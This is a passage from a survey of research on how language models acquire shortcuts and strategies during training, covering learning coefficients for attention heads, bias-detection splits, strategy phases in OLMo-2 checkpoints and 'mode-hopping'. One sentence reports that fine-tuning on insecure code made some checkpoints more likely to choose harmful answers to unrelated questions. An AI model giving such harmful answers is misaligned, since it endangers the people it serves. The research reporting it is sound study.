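Researchers can also start with one part of the network and look for the data on which it matters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) do this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using that coefficient to measure a component's complexity. To estimate it for an attention head, they keep the rest of the model fixed, make small random changes to the head's weights and record how much the loss rises on average. The coefficient is low if many nearby settings work about equally well, because it then takes little information to specify the head, and high if most small changes hurt performance. They can measure the loss on any data, so the same head can have one coefficient for general text and another for program code.

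Wang and colleagues applied this to a two-layer model with 16 heads. Heads of the same type had similar coefficients throughout training, and an algorithm given only these coefficient curves sorted the heads into the same types as an analysis of their behaviour did. In the second layer, coefficients were low for heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or closing brackets, and high for heads that had memorised many common phrases.

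Two of the heads were induction heads, with nearly identical coefficients on general text by the end of training. On code, one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other. Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and collected the tokens on which the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. Copying in code and copying in prose may therefore depend partly on different heads, even in a model this small. Disabling a head is also a way to find a useful subset, because the tokens whose loss rises most are the ones the head most helps the model predict.

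The theory behind the coefficient assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely at intermediate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

A researcher using this measure still has to choose which data to try. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) remove that step in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They took 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and estimated how each attention head would respond if a given token became slightly more common in its context. They then clustered tokens with similar responses. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this produced 510 clusters with recognisable content. The clusters separated asterisks used for multiplication from those used for emphasis, and decimal points from full stops.

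Half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler parts, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. So they are unlikely to be accidents of one small model.

### Searching for failures

In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) use two models, called the Splitter and the Predictor, to look for a way to divide a dataset so that a model trained on one part fails on the other.

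1. The Splitter assigns each example to a training part or a test part, at random to begin with.
2. A new Predictor learns from the training part and then answers the questions in the test part.
3. The Splitter learns to keep the kinds of examples that the Predictor got wrong in the test part, and to move the others out.
4. The cycle repeats until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing.

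A split can make a model fail for trivial reasons, such as too little training data or training examples that all have the same label. Bao and Barzilay therefore penalise the Splitter if the training part is far from 75% of the data or if the mix of labels differs between the parts.

They tried this on MNLI, the collection on which BERT learned the overlap shortcut. A BERT-based Predictor scored 79.4% on the test part when the split was random and 27.8% when it was learned. MNLI has three labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither), so 27.8% is worse than random guessing. In the learned split, most training pairs with negation words were labeled "contradiction", while most such test pairs had one of the other two labels. The Predictor had probably learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Researchers already knew about this shortcut, but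 the algorithm found it without any information about negation.

Because the Splitter changes the training data, it finds shortcuts that a model could learn from a dataset, but a model trained on the whole dataset may not use them. To check whether it does, a researcher could run the finished Splitter on fresh examples and test the original model on the ones the Splitter assigns to the test part.

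The method also can't find a shortcut that the data never contradict. If every polar bear in a set of photographs is on snow and every Samoyed (a white dog) is on grass, no split will reveal that a model relies only on the background. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this case by training several classifiers to agree on the labelled data and disagree on some new, unlabelled examples. Those unlabelled examples become candidate conflict examples.

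*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of hundreds or thousands of models. Models that are more accurate in the source domain are usually more accurate in the target domain too. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches for subsets of the target data on which models that are more accurate in the source domain are less accurate. Whatever improves models in the source domain makes them worse on such a subset, as a shortcut would.

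Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of model $i$ in the source domain, and let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if that model gets target example $j$ right and 0 otherwise. For a chosen subset size, OODSelect looks for the subset $S$ that minimises

$$\operatorname{corr}_i\!\left(a_i,\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} Z_{ij}\right),$$

where the correlation runs across models, after a transformation that stretches accuracies near 0 and 1.

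In one experiment, nearly 3,000 models learned to recognise animals in photographs from automatic cameras at three locations, with a fourth location as the target. The correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 target photographs and −0.77 on a selected subset of up to 1,000. The selected photographs included bobcats that were partly hidden or in infrared. Those left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all target images and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them.

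### The danger of selecting on the outcome

A search that picks examples by their results can find a pattern where none exists. Suppose that a model guesses on 10,000 yes-or-no questions at each of ten checkpoints. By luck alone, about

$$10{,}000 / 2^{10} \approx 10$$

questions will come out wrong at the first five checkpoints and right at the last five. On those ten questions, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% halfway through training, although the model has learned nothing.

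Clustering loss curves carries the same risk, because the average of curves that all drop at the same time will also drop. The best check is to test new examples. If a cluster seems to consist of appositives, a researcher can collect appositives that weren't used in the clustering and see whether the loss on them drops at the same point.

Salaudeen and colleagues took several precautions against this problem. They selected each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. When the two groups had entirely different architectures, the reversal was weaker but still present. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. The result is good evidence that these images mislead many models, but because both steps used the same images, it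 doesn't establish that all infrared images would. They also used AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were too inconsistent to settle this.

Labelling mistakes are another risk. A Splitter that sees the labels can put mislabelled examples in the test part, where a model that answers correctly will score below chance. Bao and Barzilay point out that their algorithm then detects wrong labels. In MNLI, the pattern with negation words suggests that wrong labels were not the only cause. In other datasets, a researcher should check the labels on a sample of the selected examples before concluding that the model relied on a shortcut.

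### What a cluster establishes before an intervention

A small training step of size $\eta$ on token $i$ changes the loss on token $j$ by about $-\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j$, so if the two tokens have similar gradients, a step that improves one prediction also improves the other. Similar gradients are solid evidence that the model would learn from the two tokens in similar ways, but weaker evidence that it uses the same mechanism for both. Two separate mechanisms may feed into the same later component, whose weights would then have similar gradients for both tokens. The gradients may also be similar partly because the right answer is the same word, as it is within most of the clusters that Michaud and colleagues found.

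A cluster that contains both prose and code is a good reason to test for a shared mechanism. But prose and code could share a mechanism and still fall into separate clusters because their vocabulary or format differs. Grouping examples by the components that contribute to each answer would be more direct.

A cluster's coherence, or how tightly it holds together, is a poor guide to its importance, so testing only the tightest clusters can miss large effects. Rosser tested five atoms by adding them to the model's weights or subtracting them. The largest effect came from an atom for bulleted lists with a coherence of only 0.10, which could raise the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94% or reduce it to zero. An atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.65 and could also eliminate the behaviour, but it raised the share of such answers only from 39% to 51%.

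Changes in the coefficients suggested to Wang and colleagues that some first-layer heads had stopped storing simple phrases and begun to support heads in the second layer. They tested this by altering only the signal from those heads to a second-layer head that closes brackets. The model became worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the stage of training where they had predicted the heads would change roles.

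The intervention also has to be on the right model. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) identified 13 candidate skills from the checkpoints of a small transformer that writes numbers in English words. A simpler model they built from these skills agreed with the transformer's top prediction 84.7% of the time. Deleting the messages between skills made the simpler model much worse, so those connections matter in that model. They say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking whether such interventions reflect mechanisms in the original network, and whether the same skills appear when training is repeated.

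## When in training does a strategy appear?

A model can learn a strategy early in training and drop it long before training ends. Chan and colleagues tracked this with questions about countries, which a model can answer using the countries' mentions in the training text, their position in the question or their real area. When more than one of these strategies appeared, they mostly appeared in that order. This happened both in small models they trained and in public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They could change the small models' training data and see the effect, but they could only observe the OLMo-2 models.

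### Working out which strategy a model is using

At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues gave the model every pair of countries in both orders and recorded which name it thought more likely. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts a choice between two options, to those answers:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(b + w_F \log\frac{c_t(e_1)}{c_t(e_2)} + w_V \log\frac{v(e_1)}{v(e_2)}\right).$$

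Here $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the model picks the first-named country, $e_1$. The count $c_t(e)$ is how often country $e$ has appeared in the training data up to checkpoint $t$, $v(e)$ is its area, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The weights $w_F$ and $w_V$ measure how closely the model's choices follow mention counts and area. The constant $b$ measures the model's preference for a position, and is positive if the model favours the first name and negative if it favours the last.

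France appears 211.5 million times in the full training data and Brazil 67.3 million times, so the first logarithm is about 1.1. With a positive weight, it pushes the prediction towards France. Brazil is 15 times larger, so the second logarithm is about −2.7 and pushes the prediction towards Brazil. Chan and colleagues also tried other predictors, such as population, GDP and how often two names appear together, but the three used here gave the best fit.

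To measure how much each strategy matters, they remove its term, fit the regression again and see how much worse the predictions get. For strategy $k$ at checkpoint $t$, the drop-one accuracy is

$$D_k(t) = \text{Acc}_t(\text{all three}) - \text{Acc}_t(\text{all except } k),$$

where $\text{Acc}_t$ is the share of the language model's choices, right or wrong, that the regression predicts correctly on pairs left out of the fitting. The strategy with the largest drop is the dominant one at that checkpoint.

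Drop-one accuracy tends to make position look more important than area or mentions, because area and mentions can partly stand in for each other. If a model always picks the last name, the full regression predicts every choice, but without $b$ its accuracy falls to 50%, so the drop-one accuracy for position is 50 points. If a model instead always picks the larger country, mentions still predict many of its choices without area. Area and mentions have a correlation of 0.62, so if both are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the larger country also has more mentions in about 71% of pairs. Removing area then lowers accuracy by only about 29 points. The same limit applies to mentions.

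### Changing the training data

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters (weights) on about a billion tokens, going through the data twice. Models this small didn't learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in correct statements in the same wording as the test questions. They varied the share of these statements and trained three models with each mixture.

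| Share of comparison statements | Mentions | Position | Real area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peak at step 200, fade by step 1,000 | Takes over and stays | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Same | Takes over and stays | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Same | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Skipped | Within the first 1,000 steps |

More comparison statements therefore made the correct strategy appear sooner and shortened or removed the position phase, but did not affect the mentions phase. With 1%, the drop-one accuracy for area reached 18 points by the end of training, more than half the rough maximum of 29. Because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 200 steps, the peak for mentions may have come before step 200.

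A model could do well here by memorising the statements. To test this, Chan and colleagues trained a new model on statements that left out 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs, then tested it on those pairs alone. Area became about as important for these pairs as for pairs in the training data, so the model hadn't just memorised individual answers. It may still have learned a ranking of countries instead of their areas, because the statements compared each country with well over a hundred others, and the larger countries were bigger than most of those they were compared with.

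The mentions phase depended on how unevenly the text mentions different countries. In ordinary text, a few names are very common and most are rare (a Zipfian distribution). In the ordinary training mixture, the most common country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. Chan and colleagues built other mixtures in which the ordinary text, the comparison statements, or both mentioned countries about equally often. Evening out the ordinary text made the mentions phase much weaker. Evening out both nearly removed it, and the correct strategy appeared earliest and became strongest.

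For questions about which of two people was born later, evening out the comparison statements also weakened the mentions phase. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text mentions people less often than countries, so the added statements make up a larger share of what the model sees about people.

These experiments are good evidence that the data cause the phases, at least in small models. The evidence is cleaner for the share of comparison statements, because the researchers replaced at most 1% of the text. But they had to select different passages to even out the mentions, perhaps with less about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar, so some of that effect could come from the change in subject matter.

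### Early strategies can survive alongside later ones

The small models used the mentions strategy less as training went on, but they never stopped using it. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, examined what happens inside a network to a shortcut learned early in training. They trained a small transformer on 17-line programs that contain lines such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` and end with a request for the value of one variable. To find the value of `z`, the model has to follow the chain back to 8 and ignore unrelated lines.

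For the first 800 steps, the model guessed among the digits and got about 12% right. It then learned to answer with a number from one of the first two lines of the program, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99%, wherever the answer was in the program.

Wu and colleagues then changed the starting number of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied some of the network's activity from the changed program into a run of the original. If the output switched to 3, that activity carried the answer. When the number was further down the program, the model passed it along the chain of variables. When it was on the first line of a longer chain, the model mostly moved it straight to the end of the program in an early layer, as the shortcut would. The finished model had built its general method on top of the shortcut.

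A near-perfect score at the last checkpoint can come from two mechanisms that each handle some of the examples. To find out when the general method appeared, a researcher should score only programs whose answer comes after the second line.

### The same strategies in OLMo-2

Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text without added comparison statements. The table gives the models' accuracy on country areas.

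| Model | First checkpoint tested | Lowest point | Last checkpoint | Area becomes the main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60% | 44% | 61% | Never |
| 7B | 65% | 46% | 65% | Never |
| 13B | 67% | 53% | 74% | After about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 56% | 54% | 85% | After about 400 billion tokens |

In all four models, answers depended briefly on mentions at the start of training, then mainly on position. This would explain why accuracy fell, since going by mentions gets about 71% of pairs right by the estimate above and going by position gets exactly 50%. The 13B model dropped from 68% to 54% between 17 and 26 billion tokens. The 7B model scored the same at both ends of training, so the change of strategy isn't visible from those two scores alone. Position can't explain the two smaller models' scores below 50%, so they must also have had some other tendency that led to wrong answers.

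Chan and colleagues then tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, including the populations of US states, the ages of universities and the earnings of films. They asked for both the larger and the smaller item, for 18 variants in total. At the first checkpoint, picking the name with more mentions was the dominant strategy in 15 variants, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. That strategy usually gives the wrong answer when the question asks for the smaller item, so partial knowledge of the right answers is unlikely to explain it. Some variants skipped a phase, and in some the model never learned to compare the real values, but the phases that appeared mostly came in the same order.

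The position phase also differed between tasks. After 84 billion tokens, the model picked the name listed second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs of people. After a trillion tokens, it picked the name listed first in both orders for 42% of pairs of films. Averaging over these tasks could make the two preferences cancel out.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a possible internal parallel to the preference for a position in comparisons, in the 7B model. Early in training, the model's internal activity for a question about a person depended on which person the question named. Later it depended on the order in which the text had mentioned people, even before the model could use that information. The task is different, so the two may be unrelated.

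The OLMo-2 results are correlational, and Chan and colleagues say they can't establish that the data caused the phases at this scale. They compare the failure of the 1B and 7B models to that of the small models that saw too few comparison statements, and suggest that the two OLMo-2 models lacked the capacity to learn the task.

A lack of facts is probably not the whole reason. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten finished models, including three sizes of OLMo-2, to compare two things, such as the lengths of two rivers, and to state the number for each. Ranking the items by a model's own numbers gave the right answer much more often than asking the model to compare them directly. The order of the names was the strongest shortcut in every model. Models with 32 billion parameters tended to use their numbers when these were more accurate,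 but those with 7 or 8 billion didn't. All the models used their numbers more when they could reason step by step before answering. The smaller models may therefore have known many of the relevant facts but still relied on the order of the names.

### When the first checkpoint comes too late

The mentions phase looked weaker in OLMo-2 than in the small models. This could be because the first OLMo-2 checkpoints Chan and colleagues tested came after 3 to 9 billion tokens of training, when the phase might already have been fading. They therefore retrained the 1B model from scratch and tested it every 200 steps until step 1,000, where their original series had started.

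Mentions were the dominant strategy from step 200 through step 1,000 in seven of the nine tasks. In five of those seven, their effect peaked before step 1,000. For the areas of US states, the drop-one accuracy fell from 21.3 points at step 200 to 8.3 at step 1,000. A researcher who started measuring at step 1,000 would have found the right strategy but seriously underestimated its strength.

In the other two tasks, on films' earnings and states' populations, the real value seemed to dominate from the start. Chan and colleagues think this is noise, because the 1B model was still poor at both tasks at the end of training. The drop-one accuracy for value was never above 5.4 points in these tasks, and was 0.2 in one case. A dominant strategy may therefore explain very little of what a model does, so it is best to report the size of its effect as well as which strategy dominates.

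Public models differ greatly in how often their developers saved checkpoints. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each Pythia model has 154: one before training, several at widening intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, has none between the start and step 1,000 of its main training phase. SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens. In the OLMo-2 models, the whole mentions phase on country areas would fit in a gap that size.

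Developers can fill a gap in a run's checkpoints by repeating part of the run. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a set of checkpoints made after the original run, one every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The repeated run started from the same initial weights, but Ai2 warns that its checkpoints aren't identical to the original ones because training varies somewhat unpredictably. The set doesn't cover the first 1,000 steps.

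Even a well-timed checkpoint can understate what a model would have learned in a complete run on the same amount of data. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and mathematics. One likely reason is that training usually ends with smaller and smaller changes to the weights, and the checkpoints had not yet reached that stage. A strategy that first appears at the 40-billion-token checkpoint of a long run might therefore appear earlier in a shorter one.

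### Do different models learn in the same order?

The early importance of mentions fits a broader pattern. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints on words in ordinary sentences. At first, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with how common each word is overall. Later, they correlated most strongly with how often the word follows the previous word, then the previous two words, and so on up to four. The same order appeared in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in two architectures other than the transformer. These correlations don't show that the models use such counts internally.

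The Implicit Curriculum study, *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, covers a wider range of skills and proposes that models acquire them in a similar order, learning combinations of skills after the parts. The researchers tested this with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they noted the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed 80%, then compared the order of the tasks between models.

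Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and facts, and finally reasoning in several steps. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no relationship. It was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, two 7B models trained on very different data (mainly natural language for Amber, with an emphasis on code for Crystal).

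The agreement depends heavily on what counts as acquiring a skill. When the researchers used the point at which a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. They argue that this definition is misleading, because a model whose best score is 10% would count as having acquired the skill at 5%. The objection is reasonable, but the fixed threshold may exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learns all share last place, so two models that fail the same hard tasks will have matching ranks for them even though neither model learned them.

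The timing is also imprecise. The researchers used about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens, so many tasks probably passed the threshold between the same two checkpoints. Some tests had only a few questions, such as 10 for basic arithmetic and 5 for finding a fact among irrelevant text, so one lucky answer could change when a model seems to acquire the skill.

In 54 of 76 cases, a combination of skills appeared after its parts or at the same time, as expected. In 19 cases the combination came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word or phrase. The researchers could also predict a model's progress on a combined task from its progress on tasks with similar internal representations. This suggests that related tasks develop together, but doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

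A similar order of skills also doesn't mean a similar order of strategies. With a threshold of 65%, the 13B OLMo-2 model would count as having learned to compare countries by its first checkpoint, when it mostly relied on mentions. It would then count as having lost the skill by 26 billion tokens and regained it much later with the correct strategy. A threshold of 80% avoids this problem for countries, but a better shortcut could still reach it. To compare the order of strategies across models, researchers would have to repeat the test on conflict examples.

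### Errors that appear early and stay

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) looked for strategies that a model adopts early and fails to correct. They trained a version of OPT, an open model from Meta, on 100 million words and tracked its performance on BLiMP, a test with 67 types of grammatical contrast. Each type has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". They measured whether the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentences had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and compared the first 30% of checkpoints with the last 30%.

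| Early preference | Late preference | Types of contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Grammatical | 34 |
| Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 24 |
| Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 9 |
| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 0 |

One of the 24 persistent errors had disappeared by the last few checkpoints. Manna and colleagues think that most of these preferences, right and wrong, had formed by about step 5,000 to 7,000 of 30,800. But averages over many checkpoints can hide brief reversals.

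They propose that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, as Michaelov and colleagues found, and that these word pairs sometimes favour the wrong sentence. In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" roughly 649 times as often as "irritating" does. That makes the beginning of "Patrick is about to talk to" much more predictable than it would be with "irritating", and the sentence goes wrong only at the end. If the model learns the wrong preference from these pairs, the rarer evidence against that preference may come too late or be too weak to change it.

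Manna and colleagues judged by hand whether word pairs, or in a few cases slightly longer sequences, could explain the results. Among the types they considered fair tests, they thought these sequences could explain 12 of the 14 persistent errors and all 30 types that the model got right from the start. Those 30 are effectively a control set, so a model could pass them without learning the grammatical rule. The judgements are only a first check, and the researchers plan a stronger test in which they train a simple model on word pairs alone and see whether it makes the same errors.

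Some of the errors may come from the test itself. For verbs that take no object, it compares sentences like "Robert has saluted" with ones like "Robert has gone to". The grammatical sentences often contain rarer verbs, and the ungrammatical ones often contain very common prepositions. Manna and colleagues excluded five types because of similar problems. They also added up perplexities within each type before comparing the totals, so a few sentences with very rare words could decide the result for all 1,000 pairs.

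It is also unclear whether the errors would last. The model had little training data and was less accurate overall than the reference models in an earlier BLiMP study, including one that predicts each word from only the previous four. With more training, it might have corrected more of its errors, as the 13B and 32B OLMo-2 models did when they stopped relying on position. Researchers could test whether word pairs cause the errors by making the misleading pairs rarer in the training text, much as Chan and colleagues evened out mentions of countries, and checking whether the model then learns the right preference.

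## Do related domains change strategy at the same time?

If a model copies names in prose and variable names in code with the same induction heads, anything in training that strengthens or weakens those heads should affect both kinds of copying. Scores on the two isolating subsets should then rise and fall together. Chan and colleagues' 18 comparison tasks mostly went through the same strategies in the same order, but changing at the same time is a stricter requirement, because separate mechanisms can develop in the same order at different times.

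### When both scores are rising anyway

A correlation between the two scores across checkpoints is weak evidence that the domains change strategy at the same time. Most scores rise during training, and any two steadily rising scores correlate, even if they have nothing else in common.

| Accuracy in % (invented numbers) | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
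| Code | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 | 80 |

The correlation between these two rows is 0.97. Yet each time prose gained 20 points, code gained only 10, and each time prose gained 10, code gained 25. If $A(t, d)$ is again the accuracy of checkpoint $t$ in domain $d$, the more useful quantity to correlate is the change

$$\Delta(t, d) = A(t+1, d) - A(t, d).$$

The correlation between these changes is −1 for prose and code. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each row and correlating what remains also gives −1.

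Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used both corrections on a different question in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* They measured how much training examples differ in the weights they affect, and compared this with the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. The two measures correlated positively in all 90 fine-tuning runs of language models, and in 89 after the researchers removed a linear trend.

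Neither correction is perfect. Subtracting a linear trend doesn't remove shared influences that are nonlinear, such as a sudden cut in the size of the training steps. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints are noisier than the scores, which biases the correlation between those changes towards zero. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a hundred checkpoints from one run are much weaker evidence than a hundred separately trained models.

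A high correlation between rising curves can mean little, as results in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* show. The researchers predicted the 13B OLMo-2 model's progress on 26 combined tasks from its progress on similar tasks. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves was 0.84, and the average error was 10 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the squared correlation rose slightly, to 0.86, but the average error more than doubled, to 24 points. The correlation stayed high because it mostly measures the curves' general shape, which the predictions still got right.

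### The same phases in familiar and unfamiliar text

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of domains over the course of training. They used 58 checkpoints from each of five BERT training runs. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to recognise features such as parts of speech, names and sentiment. For three tasks, they trained the probes on news and magazines and tested them on conversations and web text. For two others, the unfamiliar domain was tweets.

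Scores were generally lower in the unfamiliar domains but followed much the same course as in the familiar ones, rising steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly after that. There was no obvious period in which only the unfamiliar domains improved. One shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would a general improvement in how the model represents text. The probes show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, and the test texts weren't conflict examples. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call their study correlational and recommend interventions to check the results for any particular task.

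They also measured the angles between the directions used by probes for different tasks. The directions for related tasks overlapped more during the steep phase than before or after it. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports the opposite trend for verb agreement in different languages. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the circuits for different languages tended to become more alike over training, quickly for some pairs and gradually for others. If the amount of sharing changes during training, a single correlation over the whole run can hide a period in which two domains shared a mechanism.

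### A score that fell to zero and recovered

Drops are more informative than rises, because a general upward trend can't explain them. Wen and colleagues found many drops, which they reported in a post in May 2026 and revised as a paper that September. They tested two sizes each of two open model families, OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B). OLMo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints and Apertus has just over 40. They used six kinds of prompt, most of which set a shortcut against a better strategy.

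| Test | Example | Shortcut | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Worked examples label good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive"; the next review is "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Several equations with the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible answers | Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
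| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more; what does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Hidden identity | At least 90 facts about a historical figure such as Hitler, then a question about his doctor's name | None set in advance | Theo Morell |

On the version of the successive-answers test in which answers go up by one, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues scored this test by comparing the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so a model with no preference would get about 50%. A score of 0% therefore means that the model consistently preferred the next number in the series. Someone who tested only the middle checkpoint would conclude that the model couldn't avoid following the pattern, but the problem doesn't appear at the other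 two.

They call these sudden changes mode-hopping and saw them in all four models and all six tests, though not on every dataset. The smaller models often stayed with the shortcut instead. OLMo 3 7B, for example, scored close to 0% throughout training when asked to count letters after examples that all had the same answer.

On the hidden-identity test, the 32B model identified Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers asked only five test questions per person, 200 times each, so different answers to three or four questions could account for nearly all of this variation.

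Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

### Could the swings have a simpler cause?

Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop to zero. The test had 494 questions, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way at 81%. General weakness is also an unlikely cause, because the models' accuracy stayed between 80% and 100% throughout training when Wen and colleagues gave them the sentiment and topic datasets with the correct labels. With those labels, habit and the worked examples lead to the same answer, so the datasets effectively serve as controls.

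The models' scores on ten ordinary datasets were similarly stable. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) found that ordinary scores do fluctuate in models from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models weren't reliably steadier. But the fluctuations were much smaller. Over the last fifth of the 13B model's training, the standard deviation was between 0.5 and 2.9 points in the eight types of task that fluctuated persistently.

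Individual questions were much less stable. Nishida and colleagues saw many alternate between right and wrong until late in training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* likewise reports sudden rises and falls in the loss on single texts while the overall loss fell smoothly. An ordinary test averages over many different questions, so these changes partly cancel out. The 494 sums all have the same format and follow the same pattern of answers, so they are more likely to flip together. This may partly explain why the successive-answers score changes so sharply. It explains the flipped-answers test less well, since that test uses the same varied reviews as its control set.

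The choice of metric doesn't seem to cause the swings either, because Wen and colleagues also found them in the difference between the two probabilities.

They then considered whether the weights might be bouncing around from one training step to the next, so that a checkpoint's score depended on exactly when it was saved. To test this, they trained a checkpoint for one more step on random documents, with learning rates (which control the size of a step) up to 0.01. The probabilities barely changed, which makes step-to-step bouncing unlikely. But the checkpoints at 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens are 20 billion tokens apart, probably thousands of steps, and many small random movements could add up over that many steps.

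Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced but did not remove the swings in the successive-answers test. Nishida and colleagues averaged up to 20 checkpoints and found that averaging more of them generally gave steadier scores, so five may have been too few. A planned change in the training data is a less likely cause of the swings, because Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main training stage, in which the documents come in random order.

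### How closely do the datasets follow each other?

A model's scores on different datasets mostly don't rise and fall together, though they should if the model switched between a general "follow the shortcut" mode and a general "do the task" mode. Wen and colleagues correlated scores across checkpoints for each pair of datasets within a test, and the average correlation was usually low. In the flipped-answers test, the correlation was 0.43 between SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews) and IMDB (much longer reviews). Sentiment datasets generally had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but under 0.1 with datasets about topics, such as one that involves telling business questions from science questions.

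A correlation of 0.43 means the scores on one set of reviews account for only about 18% of the variation in the other. These correlations are between the scores themselves, so a shared upward trend could have contributed to them. That makes 0.43 somewhat weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, and the near-zero correlation for sentiment and topics more striking. The name "mode-hopping" is a little misleading if it suggests that the whole model changes mode.

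But a low correlation doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because a score also depends on the strength of the shortcut. As a simple model, let $m(t)$ be the strength of the mechanism that follows the worked examples at checkpoint $t$, and $s_d$ the strength of the old habit in domain $d$:

$$A(t, d) \approx \sigma\big(m(t) - s_d\big),$$

where $\sigma$ again converts any number into a probability. Suppose $m$ moves between 2 and 4. In a domain where $s_d = 3$, accuracy swings between 27% and 73%. Where $s_d = 8$, it never reaches 2%, and sampling noise would hide what little movement there is. The same mechanism is at work in both domains, but a researcher would see a correlation close to zero.

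Correlations between datasets were higher for larger models, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that these models' strategies are more general. Based on the simple model, another possible reason is that smaller models' scores were sometimes stuck near zero and varied too little to track changes in other scores.

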